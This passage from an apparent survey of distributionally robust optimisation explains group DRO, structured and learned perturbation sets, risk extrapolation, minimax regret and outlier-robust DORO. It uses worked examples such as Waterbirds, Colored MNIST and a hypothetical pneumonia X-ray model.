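In practice, classifiers train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which has many possible values. For such losses, Hu and colleagues also prove that some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution, provided the model can be any function and the learner knows that distribution exactly.

The other result covers limited models and finite samples, for binary classification or for predicting a single number. Any stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that penalises large errors more heavily. This is because the worst-case weight of an example depends on its loss and never decreases as the loss rises, and multiplying the gradient by such a weight has the same effect as changing the loss function. A steeper loss also makes the model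 more sensitive to outliers.

A divergence ball can still be useful in regression, where the learner usually cares about the same loss in training and in use, so lower worst-case risk is a real gain. In Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 experiments on predicting crime rates in American communities, chi-squared training greatly reduced the largest errors and raised the median error slightly. The ranking theorem doesn't apply to Wasserstein balls, where the adversary can turn correctly classified examples into errors.

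Even in classification, a limited model trained with a steeper loss can differ from the ERM model and sometimes perform better. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers to recognise digits, using features from a neural network. Most of the 60,000 training images were handwritten, and a small share were typed. The table shows the error on typed digits, in per cent, for ERM and for a chi-squared ball of radius 50, which is large enough to contain any subpopulation of at least 1%.

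| Typed share of training data | ERM | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 |
| 0.17% | 11.05 | 9.48 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 |

Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The gains on typed digits were larger for some hard digits, such as 9, but when the training set had no typed images, the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. Typed digits presumably had high losses here, so putting extra weight on high losses helped them. The method doesn't guarantee that a minority's examples will have the highest losses.

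### Structured sets

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting the adversary weight every example separately. They propose sorting the data into categories, such as classes, subtypes of a class, or times and places of collection, and requiring the adversary to give every example in a category the same weight. The adversary can then change only the proportions of the categories, and an f-divergence still limits the size of the change.

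If f(w) = (w − 1)² and the radius δ is small enough to keep all the weights positive, the worst-case risk is

ordinary risk + √δ × standard deviation of the risk across categories,

where each category counts in proportion to its size. For classifiers X and Y, let the categories be the majority and the minority, and let δ = 0.5. X has the same risk in both, so its worst-case risk is still 8%. Y's standard deviation is 21 percentage points, so its worst-case risk is 7% + 0.71 × 21% = 22%. The structured set therefore chooses X.

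Hu and colleagues compared linear classifiers trained with ERM, over a KL ball and over a structured KL set, in twelve tests on eight datasets. The table gives four of the results. Each cell gives the ordinary test error, then the test error after the adversary reweights the categories, both in per cent.

| Data and categories | ERM | KL ball | Structured set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by class | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
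| Letters, by class | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| Letters, by subtype | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |
| Satellite images, by class | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |

The structured set had a lower reweighted error than ERM in eleven of the twelve tests, all but the satellite images. The ordinary KL ball did so in only two. This comparison favours the structured set, because the test used the same categories and radius as training with that set. The structured set's ordinary error was higher than ERM's in eleven of the twelve tests, and almost double ERM's on the letters grouped by subtype.

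## Perturbation sets built from several domains

If the training data have domain labels, such as the camera or hospital each example came from, the learner can use the differences between domains as evidence of how future data might differ. A ball around one training distribution is defined without these labels. The simplest perturbation set that uses them is the one in group DRO, which contains every mixture of the m training domains.

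A mixture has m weights that sum to one, so the adversary can choose only m − 1 of them freely. Krueger and colleagues point out that this number does not depend on how complicated the data are. The 243 training cameras in iWildCam give the adversary 242 free weights, whereas one that could reweight all 129,809 photographs separately would have 129,808. An adversary that reweights cameras can move all the weight to one camera, which is a very large shift, but it can't single out that camera's blurriest photographs.

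The set covers any kind of shift that occurs between the training domains, including changes in the correct label for a given input. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, the input is 0, 1 or 2 and the label has two possible values. Domains 1 and 2 differ in how often each label occurs when the input is 2, and domains 1 and 3 differ in how often inputs 0 and 1 occur. Mixtures of the three domains cover both changes, up to the sizes seen in training. They do not cover a change in the labels for input 0, because how often each label occurs for that input is the same in all three domains.

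### Defining the groups

When the domains are groups within one dataset, someone has to decide where to divide it. Sagawa and colleagues choose an attribute that they suspect the model will misuse, and make one group for each combination of label and attribute. In Waterbirds, the attribute is the background. About 95% of the waterbirds in the training data are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a classifier that ignores the bird and reports the background is right 95% of the time. Its worst-case risk depends on the grouping:

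| Grouping | Largest group risk of the background rule |
|---|---|
| No groups | 5% |
| By label | 5% |
| By background | 15% |
| By label and background | 100% |

A classifier that uses the bird's own features and is wrong 20% of the time in every group would have a higher worst-group error than the background rule under the first three groupings. Its worst-group error is lower only under the fourth, where waterbirds on land form their own group. The protection therefore depends on the designer suspecting that backgrounds are a problem and building that suspicion into the objective through the choice of groups.

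Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). It also assumes that each example belongs to exactly one group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) relaxes this assumption by giving each example a probability of belonging to each group, which helps when annotators can't be sure which group is right.

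#### When the relevant split is missing

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, call a partition clean if each group contains a single combination of label and attribute. If the partition accounts for every misleading attribute, some mixture of the groups makes those attributes useless for predicting the label. Other partitions may have no such mixture. In the paper's illustration, there are two groups, and half the examples in each have a certain attribute. The table shows how many have label 1.

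| | Label 1, attribute absent | Label 1, attribute present |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |

In both groups, label 1 is 50 percentage points more common when the attribute is present, so the gap is also 50 points in every mixture. Weakening the link between the attribute and the label would require more weight on examples with the attribute and label 0. These are all in group 2, but giving that group more weight also increases the weight on examples with neither the attribute nor label 1, which strengthen the link again.

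Zhou and colleagues respond by letting the adversary reweight examples within each group as well as the groups themselves. Their method was more robust than ERM and group DRO on face, sentence-pair and toxic-comment data, under several partitions. However, an adversary that can reweight individual examples can also give more weight to mislabelled ones, a danger that whole-group weights mostly avoid.

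An approximate grouping can still help a great deal. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without using the celebrities' sex, the attribute correlated with hair colour. Instead, they used whether the person wore lipstick, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is closely correlated with sex in these photographs, so we can't infer from this result how group DRO would do if the designer had missed the problem altogether.

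### Restricting the proportions

The set of all mixtures includes extreme ones, such as a population made up entirely of the rarest group. Wang and colleagues' method can exclude these by keeping the weights within a chosen distance of a prior guess. As before, a smaller set gives a weaker guarantee.

Zhou and colleagues instead apply CVaR to groups, which caps each group's weight at a fixed multiple of its share of the training data. If the multiple is five, a group that supplies 1% of the data can have at most 5% of the weight. If a model has a risk of 0.9 on that group and 0.1 on all the others, its worst-case risk is only 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. The cap suits a learner who expects moderate changes in the mix of groups, but it gives little protection to people in a very small group.

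Wang and colleagues narrow the set in another way when they have unlabelled inputs from the target domain. They fix the distribution of inputs to match the target and mix only the source domains' label distributions for each input. With unlabelled scans from a new hospital, for example, training has to account only for uncertainty about the diagnoses, not for every possible mix of scans.

### Changes within a group

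Group DRO treats the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land as representative of all such birds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) puts a Wasserstein ball around each group's training distribution and then takes all mixtures of the distributions in those balls. It measures distance between features from a neural network's second-to-last layer, where a small movement is more likely to be a meaningful change to the image than it would be in raw pixels. The distance between examples with different labels is infinite, so labels stay fixed.

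The radius for a group of n_g examples is ε/√n_g. The Waterbirds dataset has about 3,500 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land, so the radius for the second group is about eight times as large. Jo and colleagues use a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far each example can move, rather than how far examples move on average. They report that their method stayed accurate when they changed which minority examples went into the training and test sets, while earlier robust methods failed.

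Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use a similar set, but penalise the adversary for moving examples, with a fixed weight γ. They divided the Adult dataset into six groups by race and income. They made all education levels equally common in the training data but kept the levels' natural proportions in the test data. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% for ERM, 3% for a Wasserstein ball around the whole dataset, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the combined set.

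The last two figures are close relative to their standard deviations over ten runs, which were 4 and 6 percentage points. The difference was larger in a second test, which varied the share of highly educated people from 10% to 90%. The combined set scored 60% to 63% and group DRO about 40% to 45%. Konti and colleagues reported each method that uses γ at its best value. This gave their method an advantage over group DRO, which has no γ, but probably a small one, since their method's accuracy changed little across a wide range of values.

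### Subpopulations of a minimum size

Without group labels, the learner can use the CVaR set, which contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen fraction of the data. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) call the choice of set subjective when the test distribution is unknown. They train several networks, each on a different fraction of the highest-loss examples in every batch, ranging from half the batch to all of it. If the networks disagree about an input, the user can treat the prediction as uncertain.

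The minimum size is one half by default because training on very few examples makes the updates unstable. At 30%, only 38 examples from a batch of 128 would remain. But a minimum of one half guarantees little for minorities, because a group that makes up 10% of the data is protected only to the extent that its examples happen to have high losses.

### A learned adversary

A divergence ball lets the adversary upweight unrelated examples, and group DRO needs someone to define the groups. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, seek a compromise by using a neural network as the adversary. Their perturbation set contains the distributions that a particular kind of generative model can represent, within a limited KL divergence from the training data. For text, the adversary is a small language model.

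The method works as follows:

1. Train the language model on the ordinary training data, and keep a copy of it.
2. Give each training example a weight equal to the adversary's probability for it divided by the copy's probability. These weights are all 1 at first.
3. Update the classifier on the weighted losses.
4. Train the adversary on real examples weighted in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so that it assigns more probability to text the classifier finds hard. Then return to step 2.

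Step 4 uses the same weights as a KL ball, but they affect the classifier only through the language model. A language model that raises the probability of one sentence usually raises it for similar sentences too, so the adversary tends to give more weight to recognisable types of text. The classifier never trains on generated text, so a poor adversary cannot make it train on nonsense.

Michel and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews. They added "so," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, which made the prefix a misleading clue. They then used two collections of tweets labelled for offensive language, and grouped the tweets by label and by an automatic estimate of the writer's dialect. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

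| Method | Film reviews | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 |
| KL ball | 28.1 | 54.1 | 17.5 |
| Learned adversary | 35.0 | 69.1 | 30.3 |
| Group DRO with group labels | 67.7 | 74.5 | 55.2 |

The learned adversary did best of the methods without group labels, though the standard deviation of its results between runs was 9 to 10 percentage points on the film reviews and the larger set of tweets. Average accuracy on the film reviews also fell from 95.1% to 84.2%. Group labels improved results more than the adversary did in all three tests. Even labelling only the validation data helped a lot. When these labels were used to decide when to stop training, ERM scored 34.1% on the larger set of tweets and the learned adversary 47.6%.

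Training can be unstable, and the simplest version of the game diverged even on a two-dimensional problem. Without group labels, it is also hard to choose when to stop. On the film reviews, stopping at the best average validation accuracy gave 0% accuracy on the worst group. Michel and colleagues raised this to 32% by saving earlier adversaries and choosing the classifier that did best against all of them, and to 51% by using the true groups to choose. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) adds that the method needs a generative model with computable probabilities, which can take more computation to train than the classifier.

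### Risk extrapolation

The mixture weights so far have all been zero or more. Krueger and colleagues allow negative weights, so that the adversary can go beyond the differences seen in training. Their minimax version of risk extrapolation minimises

max over λ of Σ λ_e R_e(θ), where Σ λ_e = 1 and every λ_e ≥ λ_min.

To find the maximum, first give each of the m domains the smallest allowed weight, λ_min. This leaves a weight of 1 − mλ_min, and the adversary gains most by putting all of it on the domain with the highest risk. This gives the formula stated earlier:

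(1 − mλ_min) max_e R_e(θ) + λ_min Σ_e R_e(θ).

As λ_min falls from 1/m to 0, the score changes from the plain average to the group DRO objective. If λ_min is negative, every domain except the worst has a negative weight, so reducing the risk in those domains makes the score worse. With two domains, the score is then the larger risk plus |λ_min| times the difference between the risks.

Take models 1 and 2 from the earlier example with two cameras, and add a model 4 that has the same risk on both.

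| Model | Risk on A | Risk on B | Average (λ_min = 1/2) | Group DRO (λ_min = 0) | λ_min = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With λ_min = −1, the learner chooses model 4, even though model 2 is better on both cameras. Group DRO would never prefer model 4 to model 2. Choosing model 4 makes sense only if we expect future cameras to differ more than A and B do.

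#### Negative probabilities

Some extrapolated domains could exist. In the earlier example, deer appear in 20% of camera A's photographs and 60% of camera B's. Weights of −1 on A and 2 on B give a domain where the share is 2 × 60% − 20% = 100%. If deer look the same at both cameras, and the other animals do too, this is a valid distribution that no mixture of the two could reach. But weights of −1.5 and 2.5 give 120% deer and −20% other animals, which is not a valid distribution.

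The objective is well defined even though no real domain has negative probabilities. As Krueger and colleagues explain, a negative probability has the same effect as a positive one with the sign of the loss reversed. A higher loss on those examples therefore lowers the extrapolated risk. One drawback is that this risk may not be convex even when each domain's risk is.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate the benefit of requiring equal risks with a model that must tell positive inputs from negative ones without any useful clues. Missing a positive input gives a loss of 4, and a false alarm gives a loss of 2. Suppose that 10% of inputs are positive in one training domain and 20% in the other. ERM and group DRO both always answer "negative", with risks of 0.4 and 0.8. In a domain with only positive inputs, this model's risk would be 4. Requiring equal risks leads to a model that answers "positive"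 two thirds of the time, which has a risk of 1.33 whatever the share of positive inputs. This model is a good choice if the share could be anything, but a poor one if it stays near 20%.

#### The variance penalty

Krueger and colleagues prefer a simpler version in practice, which minimises

Σ_e R_e(θ) + β × variance of the risks.

Setting β = 0 gives an equally weighted sum of the risks, and a larger β puts more emphasis on making them equal. The variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of risks, including each risk paired with itself. With two domains, the minimax version penalises the absolute difference instead, so its gradient jumps whenever the larger risk becomes the smaller one. The gradient of the variance changes smoothly, which may explain why the variance version was more stable in the paper's experiments. As β grows or λ_min becomes more negative, both versions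 approach a strict requirement of equal risks.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task described earlier, shows why negative weights can matter. A model that uses only colour is 80% and 90% accurate in the two training domains, while one that uses only shape is at most 75% accurate in any domain.

Colour therefore also gives a lower risk on every mixture of the training domains. The same is true of any feature that gives a lower risk in every training domain, because the risk on a mixture is an average of the domain risks with non-negative weights.

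With negative weights, the colour classifier's score is 0.20 + 0.10|λ_min| and the shape classifier's is always 0.25, so the shape classifier is preferred once λ_min is below −0.5. The test domain, where colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time, corresponds to weights of 8 and −7 on the training domains, because 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. At λ_min = −7, the colour classifier's score is 0.90, which equals its error rate in the test domain.

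The table shows the results that Krueger and colleagues obtained, as accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| Risk extrapolation, minimax | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Risk extrapolation, variance | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on digits without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Colour and shape together can't give more than 85% average accuracy in the training domains, so ERM and group DRO must also have memorised some examples.

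Krueger and colleagues chose the training settings using the test domain, and state that this makes the task unsuitable for comparing methods. The settings matter a great deal, especially the point in training when the penalty becomes strong. If this happens too early, the network learns to make the same prediction for every digit. By late in training, the network has memorised the training data, so all the risks are already close to zero and nearly equal when the penalty becomes strong. Krueger and colleagues also tried 340 random settings for the variance penalty on three harder versions of the task. When the training domains differed greatly in their digits or shades of colour, only 2% to 24% of the settings beat random guessing.

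They also tested the variance penalty on four datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark suite, and chose the settings using only the training domains. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of ERM's on each dataset. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, it scored 52.1% and ERM scored 52.0%. The method beat ERM on two simulated robot-control tasks with misleading inputs, using settings chosen on a third task. The experiments show that risk extrapolation can remove a misleading feature, but they give little reason to expect it to do so when nobody can check its settings against the test domain.

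#### When equal risks remove a misleading feature

Equalising the risks discourages the use of colour only because colour predicts the label better in one training domain than in the other. If colour predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both, the colour classifier would already have equal risks, and no value of λ_min or β would discourage it.

Krueger and colleagues prove that making risks equal across domains can lead to a model that uses only the causes of the outcome. The data must include all those causes, the domains must differ only through changes to the inputs, and the outcome must be equally predictable at every value of the inputs. For linear models with normally distributed noise and squared error, three domains per input variable are enough if an experimenter sets that variable to a different value in each. A wrong coefficient makes the risk a quadratic function of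 that value, which can equal the risk in the original data at no more than two values. Few real datasets come from experiments like this. If some domains are noisier than others, making the risks equal can favour the wrong features.

A designer who suspects colour can more simply use group DRO with four groups, one for each combination of label and colour. The colour classifier is always wrong in two of these groups, while the shape classifier is wrong about 25% of the time in all four. Risk extrapolation is for cases where nobody knows which feature to suspect. It assumes instead that the differences between domains will continue in the same direction.

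### Choosing a set

The table summarises when each set is a good choice and what the learner needs in order to use it.

| Set | Assumption about future data | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| All mixtures of domains | Close to some mix of the training domains | Domain labels |
| Groups by label and attribute | Only the group proportions change | The right attribute, labelled throughout |
| Restricted proportions | The mix stays within known limits | Records or forecasts of the mix |
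| Neighbourhoods around groups | Examples within a group also change slightly | Group labels and a sensible distance |
| Subpopulations of a minimum size | Any large enough part of the training data | A minimum size, but no group labels |
| Learned adversary | Shifts follow patterns that a generative model can represent | A good generative model and a way to decide when to stop |
| Risk extrapolation | Differences between domains may grow | Domains that vary in the relevant way and are about equally noisy |

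Leaving out one domain at a time is a good way to test whether the set is too small. If the risk in the omitted domain is well above the worst-case risk calculated in training, but the risk on fresh data from the training domains is not, the omitted domain differs in some way that the set does not cover. If the risk on the fresh data is also too high, the model has overfitted, and a larger set may not be the right remedy.

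The perturbation set is probably too large if the robust model does little better than a constant prediction, or if the worst-case weights describe a population that no expert expects to see. Another sign is that enlarging the set keeps raising the average risk without improving results in held-out domains.

#### A hospital example

A team might want to train a model to detect pneumonia using 20,000 chest X-rays from four hospitals. Staff use portable scanners mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the model might learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

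| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1,600 | 400 |
| No pneumonia | 1,800 | 16,200 |

A rule that diagnoses pneumonia whenever the scanner is portable is wrong on 2,200 X-rays, or 11%. If the pattern is the same at every hospital, the rule's risk is 11% at all four hospitals, so neither grouping by hospital nor risk extrapolation across hospitals would help. The team should instead group by diagnosis and scanner, which gives the rule a risk of 100% in two of the four groups.

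The next choice is how far the proportions can move. Suppose model K has a risk of 10% on pneumonia patients with portable scans and 30% on those with fixed scans. For patients without pneumonia, its risk is 12% with portable scans and 4% with fixed scans. Model L has a risk of 20% in every group. If every mixture of these groups is allowed, L is the robust choice, because its worst-case risk is 20% and K's is 30%. But K's worst case is a hospital where every patient has pneumonia and gets a fixed scan. On the team's own data, K is wrong 5.7% of the time and L is wrong 20% of the time.

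If hospital records show that between 5% and 30% of X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, the team can limit the total weight on pneumonia patients to that range and leave the choice of scanner free. K's worst-case risk is then 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 12% = 17.4%, so K becomes the robust choice. This calculation assumes that both kinds of error are equally serious. If missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, the team should assign a larger loss to missed cases rather than inflate the weight on pneumonia patients.

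The team then trains on three hospitals and tests on the fourth, leaving out each hospital in turn. Suppose the model's error is 25% at one left-out hospital, but stays below the calculated worst case on fresh X-rays from the other three. The team should look for what is different at that hospital, such as the make of scanner, and add it to the grouping if the other hospitals have enough examples. If they don't, neighbourhoods around the groups may help, provided the difference is small. The team will need a fifth hospital for the final test, because it has used the first four to choose the perturbation set.

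## Domains with unequal noise, and outliers

Some domains have a higher risk because they contain errors that no model can avoid. A camera with a scratched lens takes photographs in which nobody could identify the animal, and a hospital with careless records supplies wrong diagnoses. DRO compares raw risks, so the noisiest domain can receive most or all of the weight even when the model has little room to improve on it.

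### Noise in the worked example

The model again predicts a single number θ for domains A and B. Every outcome in A is still 0, but the outcomes in B now have mean 1 and variance v. The risk on A remains θ², and the risk on B rises to (1 − θ)² + v.

The ERM solution doesn't change, because v adds the same amount to B's risk whatever θ is. But the worst-case solution moves to θ = (1 + v)/2, where the two risks are equal, as long as v is at most 1.

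| Noise variance in B | Worst-case θ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Risk on A | Risk on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The weights balance the gradients of the two risks. At θ = 0.75, the slopes are 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so they cancel when B has three times A's weight.

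Once the variance reaches 1, A has no influence on the solution. With a variance of 2, moving θ from 0.5 to 1 reduces B's risk from 2.25 to 2 but raises A's from 0.25 to 1. Słowik and Bottou describe the same problem for data from bad cameras, where small gains in the deficient domain can greatly reduce performance everywhere else.

### Minimising regret instead of risk

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, subtract from each risk the lowest risk that any model in the class can reach on the same distribution. The difference is called regret, or excess risk. Minimax regret optimisation (MRO) solves

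min over θ of max over P in U of [R_P(θ) − min over θ′ of R_P(θ′)].

In the worked example, the lowest possible risks are 0 on A and v on B. The regrets are therefore θ² and (1 − θ)², and MRO's answer is θ = 0.5 however noisy B is.

Agarwal and Zhang give an example with infinitely many domains. Every outcome is 0 or 1, and the share of ones in a domain, μ, can be anything from 1/2 to 1. A model that predicts θ everywhere has a squared-error risk of

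(θ − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The second term, the noise, is largest at μ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, and vanishes at μ = 1. DRO predicts 1/2, which is the best answer for the noisiest domain. Its worst regret is 1/4, in the domain where every outcome is 1 and a perfect prediction was possible. MRO predicts 3/4, the midpoint of the range, and its regret is at most 1/16.

DRO still has the lower worst-case risk. Its prediction of 1/2 gives a risk of 1/4 in every domain, whereas predicting 3/4 gives a risk of 5/16 where μ = 1/2. DRO's prediction also has the lower regret in every domain where μ is below 5/8.

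### When regret makes the worse choice

Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case that favours DRO, with three models and two distributions. Model 3 is very slightly worse than model 2 on the first distribution, by 0.01 in their table.

| Model | Risk on 1 | Risk on 2 | Largest risk | Regret on 1 | Regret on 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
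| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

MRO chooses model 2 and DRO chooses model 3. Agarwal and Zhang call model 3 "arguably the right choice", since it is 0.01 worse on one distribution but 0.5 better on the other. They expect such cases when the best model varies greatly between distributions, possibly because of overfitting.

Model 1 causes the problem because the other two models' regret on the first distribution is measured against its perfect score. Without model 1, the largest regrets would be 0.5 for model 2 and 0.01 for model 3, so MRO would choose model 3. Adding a model that neither method would pick can therefore change MRO's choice between the others. This cannot happen with DRO, which scores each model separately.

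Researchers in other fields have found a similar trade-off. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a paper on controlling systems with random disturbances, notes that minimising regret can balance performance better across the set of distributions, but may raise the worst-case expected cost. According to *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026), minimising regret may even protect less against the worst case than a simple decision based on the predicted distribution, because it gives up savings in bad scenarios to pursue gains in the best ones.

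DRO can also perform poorly when the goal is low regret. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies least-squares regression where the future distribution lies within a small Wasserstein distance of the observed one. As that distance approaches zero, the regret of DRO and many simpler methods shrinks at the best possible rate. At a fixed distance, however, DRO's regret on some problems exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions. MRO and a simpler method that penalises the spectral norm of the coefficient matrix both avoid this.

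The right criterion depends on what the loss represents. An unavoidable misdiagnosis harms a patient as much as an avoidable one, so someone who wants to help the worst-off patients has a reason to count both. But this is a poor reason to make the model much worse for everyone else when the worst-off gain almost nothing. The noisy example with a variance of 2 comes close to this.

### What the regret guarantee promises

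Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, the perturbation set is finite, and training uses n examples. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with high probability, the learned model's regret on every distribution in the set is at most

the smallest worst-case regret of any model + a margin of order B/√n.

B is the largest importance weight needed to turn the training distribution into a distribution in the set. If the set includes the distribution of a group that supplies 1% of the data, B is at least 100. With 10,000 examples, B/√n is at least 1, which gives no guarantee for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

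The full theorem is more useful. Its main term is the square root of (average squared weight)/n, which equals one over the square root of the effective sample size. For the 1% group, the effective sample size is 100 and the term is 0.1, ignoring constants and a factor that grows with the complexity of the models and the set.

DRO has a similar guarantee for risk, with the same margin. Suppose the same model is the best possible in two domains, with a risk of 0.05 in the quiet one and 0.4 in the noisy one. MRO guarantees a risk of at most 0.05 plus the margin in the quiet domain, whereas DRO guarantees only 0.4 plus the margin in both.

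Regret can also be easier to estimate than risk. Noise in the outcomes affects two models' losses on the same examples in similar ways, so much of it cancels when we subtract one loss from the other. For squared error and a convex class of models, the margin shrinks to order B/n if some model has almost no regret anywhere, but DRO's worst-case risk cannot in general approach its optimum faster than 1/√n.

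### Choosing the offsets

Regret is one case of a more general objective, which Słowik and Bottou call calibrated DRO:

min over θ of max over e of [R_e(θ) − r_e].

The numbers r_e are offsets, also called baselines or calibration terms, of the same kind as in the converse theorem. Setting them all to zero gives DRO, and setting each to its domain's lowest possible risk gives MRO. Słowik and Bottou also describe a method by Meinshausen and Bühlmann that uses the variance of the outcome in each domain as the offset. Under squared error, this variance is the risk of the best constant prediction, so the method maximises the smallest variance that the model explains in any domain. The extra term that Sagawa and colleagues used to favour small groups is also an offset.

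Offsets decide which domains become active. In the worked example, as long as both domains are active, the answer is

θ = (1 + v + r_A − r_B)/2,

and B's weight is equal to θ. Lowering B's offset by 0.2 therefore raises both the prediction and B's weight by 0.1. If B's offset is low enough, A gets no weight. Choosing the offsets amounts to deciding how much worse the model may be in one domain than in another, which Słowik and Bottou warn can be highly controversial when the domains are groups of people.

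They recommend first training a separate model for each group, adding down-weighted data from the other groups if the group is small. If the best performance for some group is unacceptable, the team should improve its data or the model before using DRO, because no shared model of the same kind can do better for that group. Otherwise, each group's best risk becomes its offset. This check also catches groups that have low regret but very high risk.

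#### Estimating each domain's lowest risk

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate the offsets in three stages:

1. Train a separate model for each domain.
2. Measure its risk on fresh examples from that domain.
3. Train the shared model on the worst case of its risk minus these estimates.

Errors in the offsets increase the final optimisation error by at most twice the largest offset error. A second version trains all the models at once and can stop at any time. Both versions need an extra model for each domain, or 243 extra models for the iWildCam training cameras.

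The errors tend to disadvantage small domains. A model trained on few examples usually has a higher risk than the best possible one, so the estimated offset is too high. The shared model's regret then looks smaller than it is, and the domain gets too little weight. In the worked example, an offset for B that is 0.2 too high moves the answer from 0.5 to 0.4.

To save computation, Zhang and colleagues suggest taking all the offsets from one reference model, such as the one with the lowest average risk across domains. But if the reference minimises a weighted average of the domain risks, it is already a solution by the converse theorem, so training may return it unchanged. The shortcut is useful only if the final model can improve on the reference in every domain, perhaps because the reference is a smaller network.

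#### A recent case

In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to imitate three specialised teachers, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the teacher's, and its normal size differs between teachers. When they used the raw loss, group DRO eventually gave the whole training budget to code. Instruction following got almost no extra training, even though it had fallen furthest below its own best level.

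Their method compares each domain's loss with the lowest level it has reached so far. It also limits the effect of sudden spikes and responds less to differences that are small compared with the noise. In a run of ordinary group DRO, the domain with the highest estimated loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. The new method came first on five of six benchmarks. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 26.7%, compared with 23.9% for group DRO.

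Most of the improvement apparently came from handling noise better. In a single run without the worst-case step, the method still scored 26.2% on AIME24, and its score on one of the instruction-following benchmarks rose.

### Outliers

Offsets help little when the adversary can reweight individual examples. A flexible model can fit any single example, so the lowest possible loss on that example is zero even if its label is wrong. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses. CVaR over the worst 10% of examples gives them 10% of the weight, and CVaR over the worst 1% gives them all of it.

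In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such examples explain DRO's poor results on real data. They trained small neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend within two years. CVaR and chi-squared DRO were both less accurate than ERM, even on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times. Both DRO methods were accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049 of 5,049 examples.

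This doesn't prove that the removed examples were bad data, since hard but correct examples also have high losses. *Contextures* (2025), which later recounts the experiments, raises this objection and answers it with another test. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned dataset, ERM's accuracy fell slightly, while both DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

#### Dropping the highest losses

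Zhai and colleagues' remedy is distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO). It assumes that a fraction ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. DORO looks for the fraction ε whose removal lowers the DRO risk the most, and then minimises the worst-case risk on the rest. In practice, each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every example in a batch and sort the losses.
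2. Ignore the highest fraction ε.
3. Calculate the CVaR or chi-squared risk of the remaining examples and update the model to reduce it.

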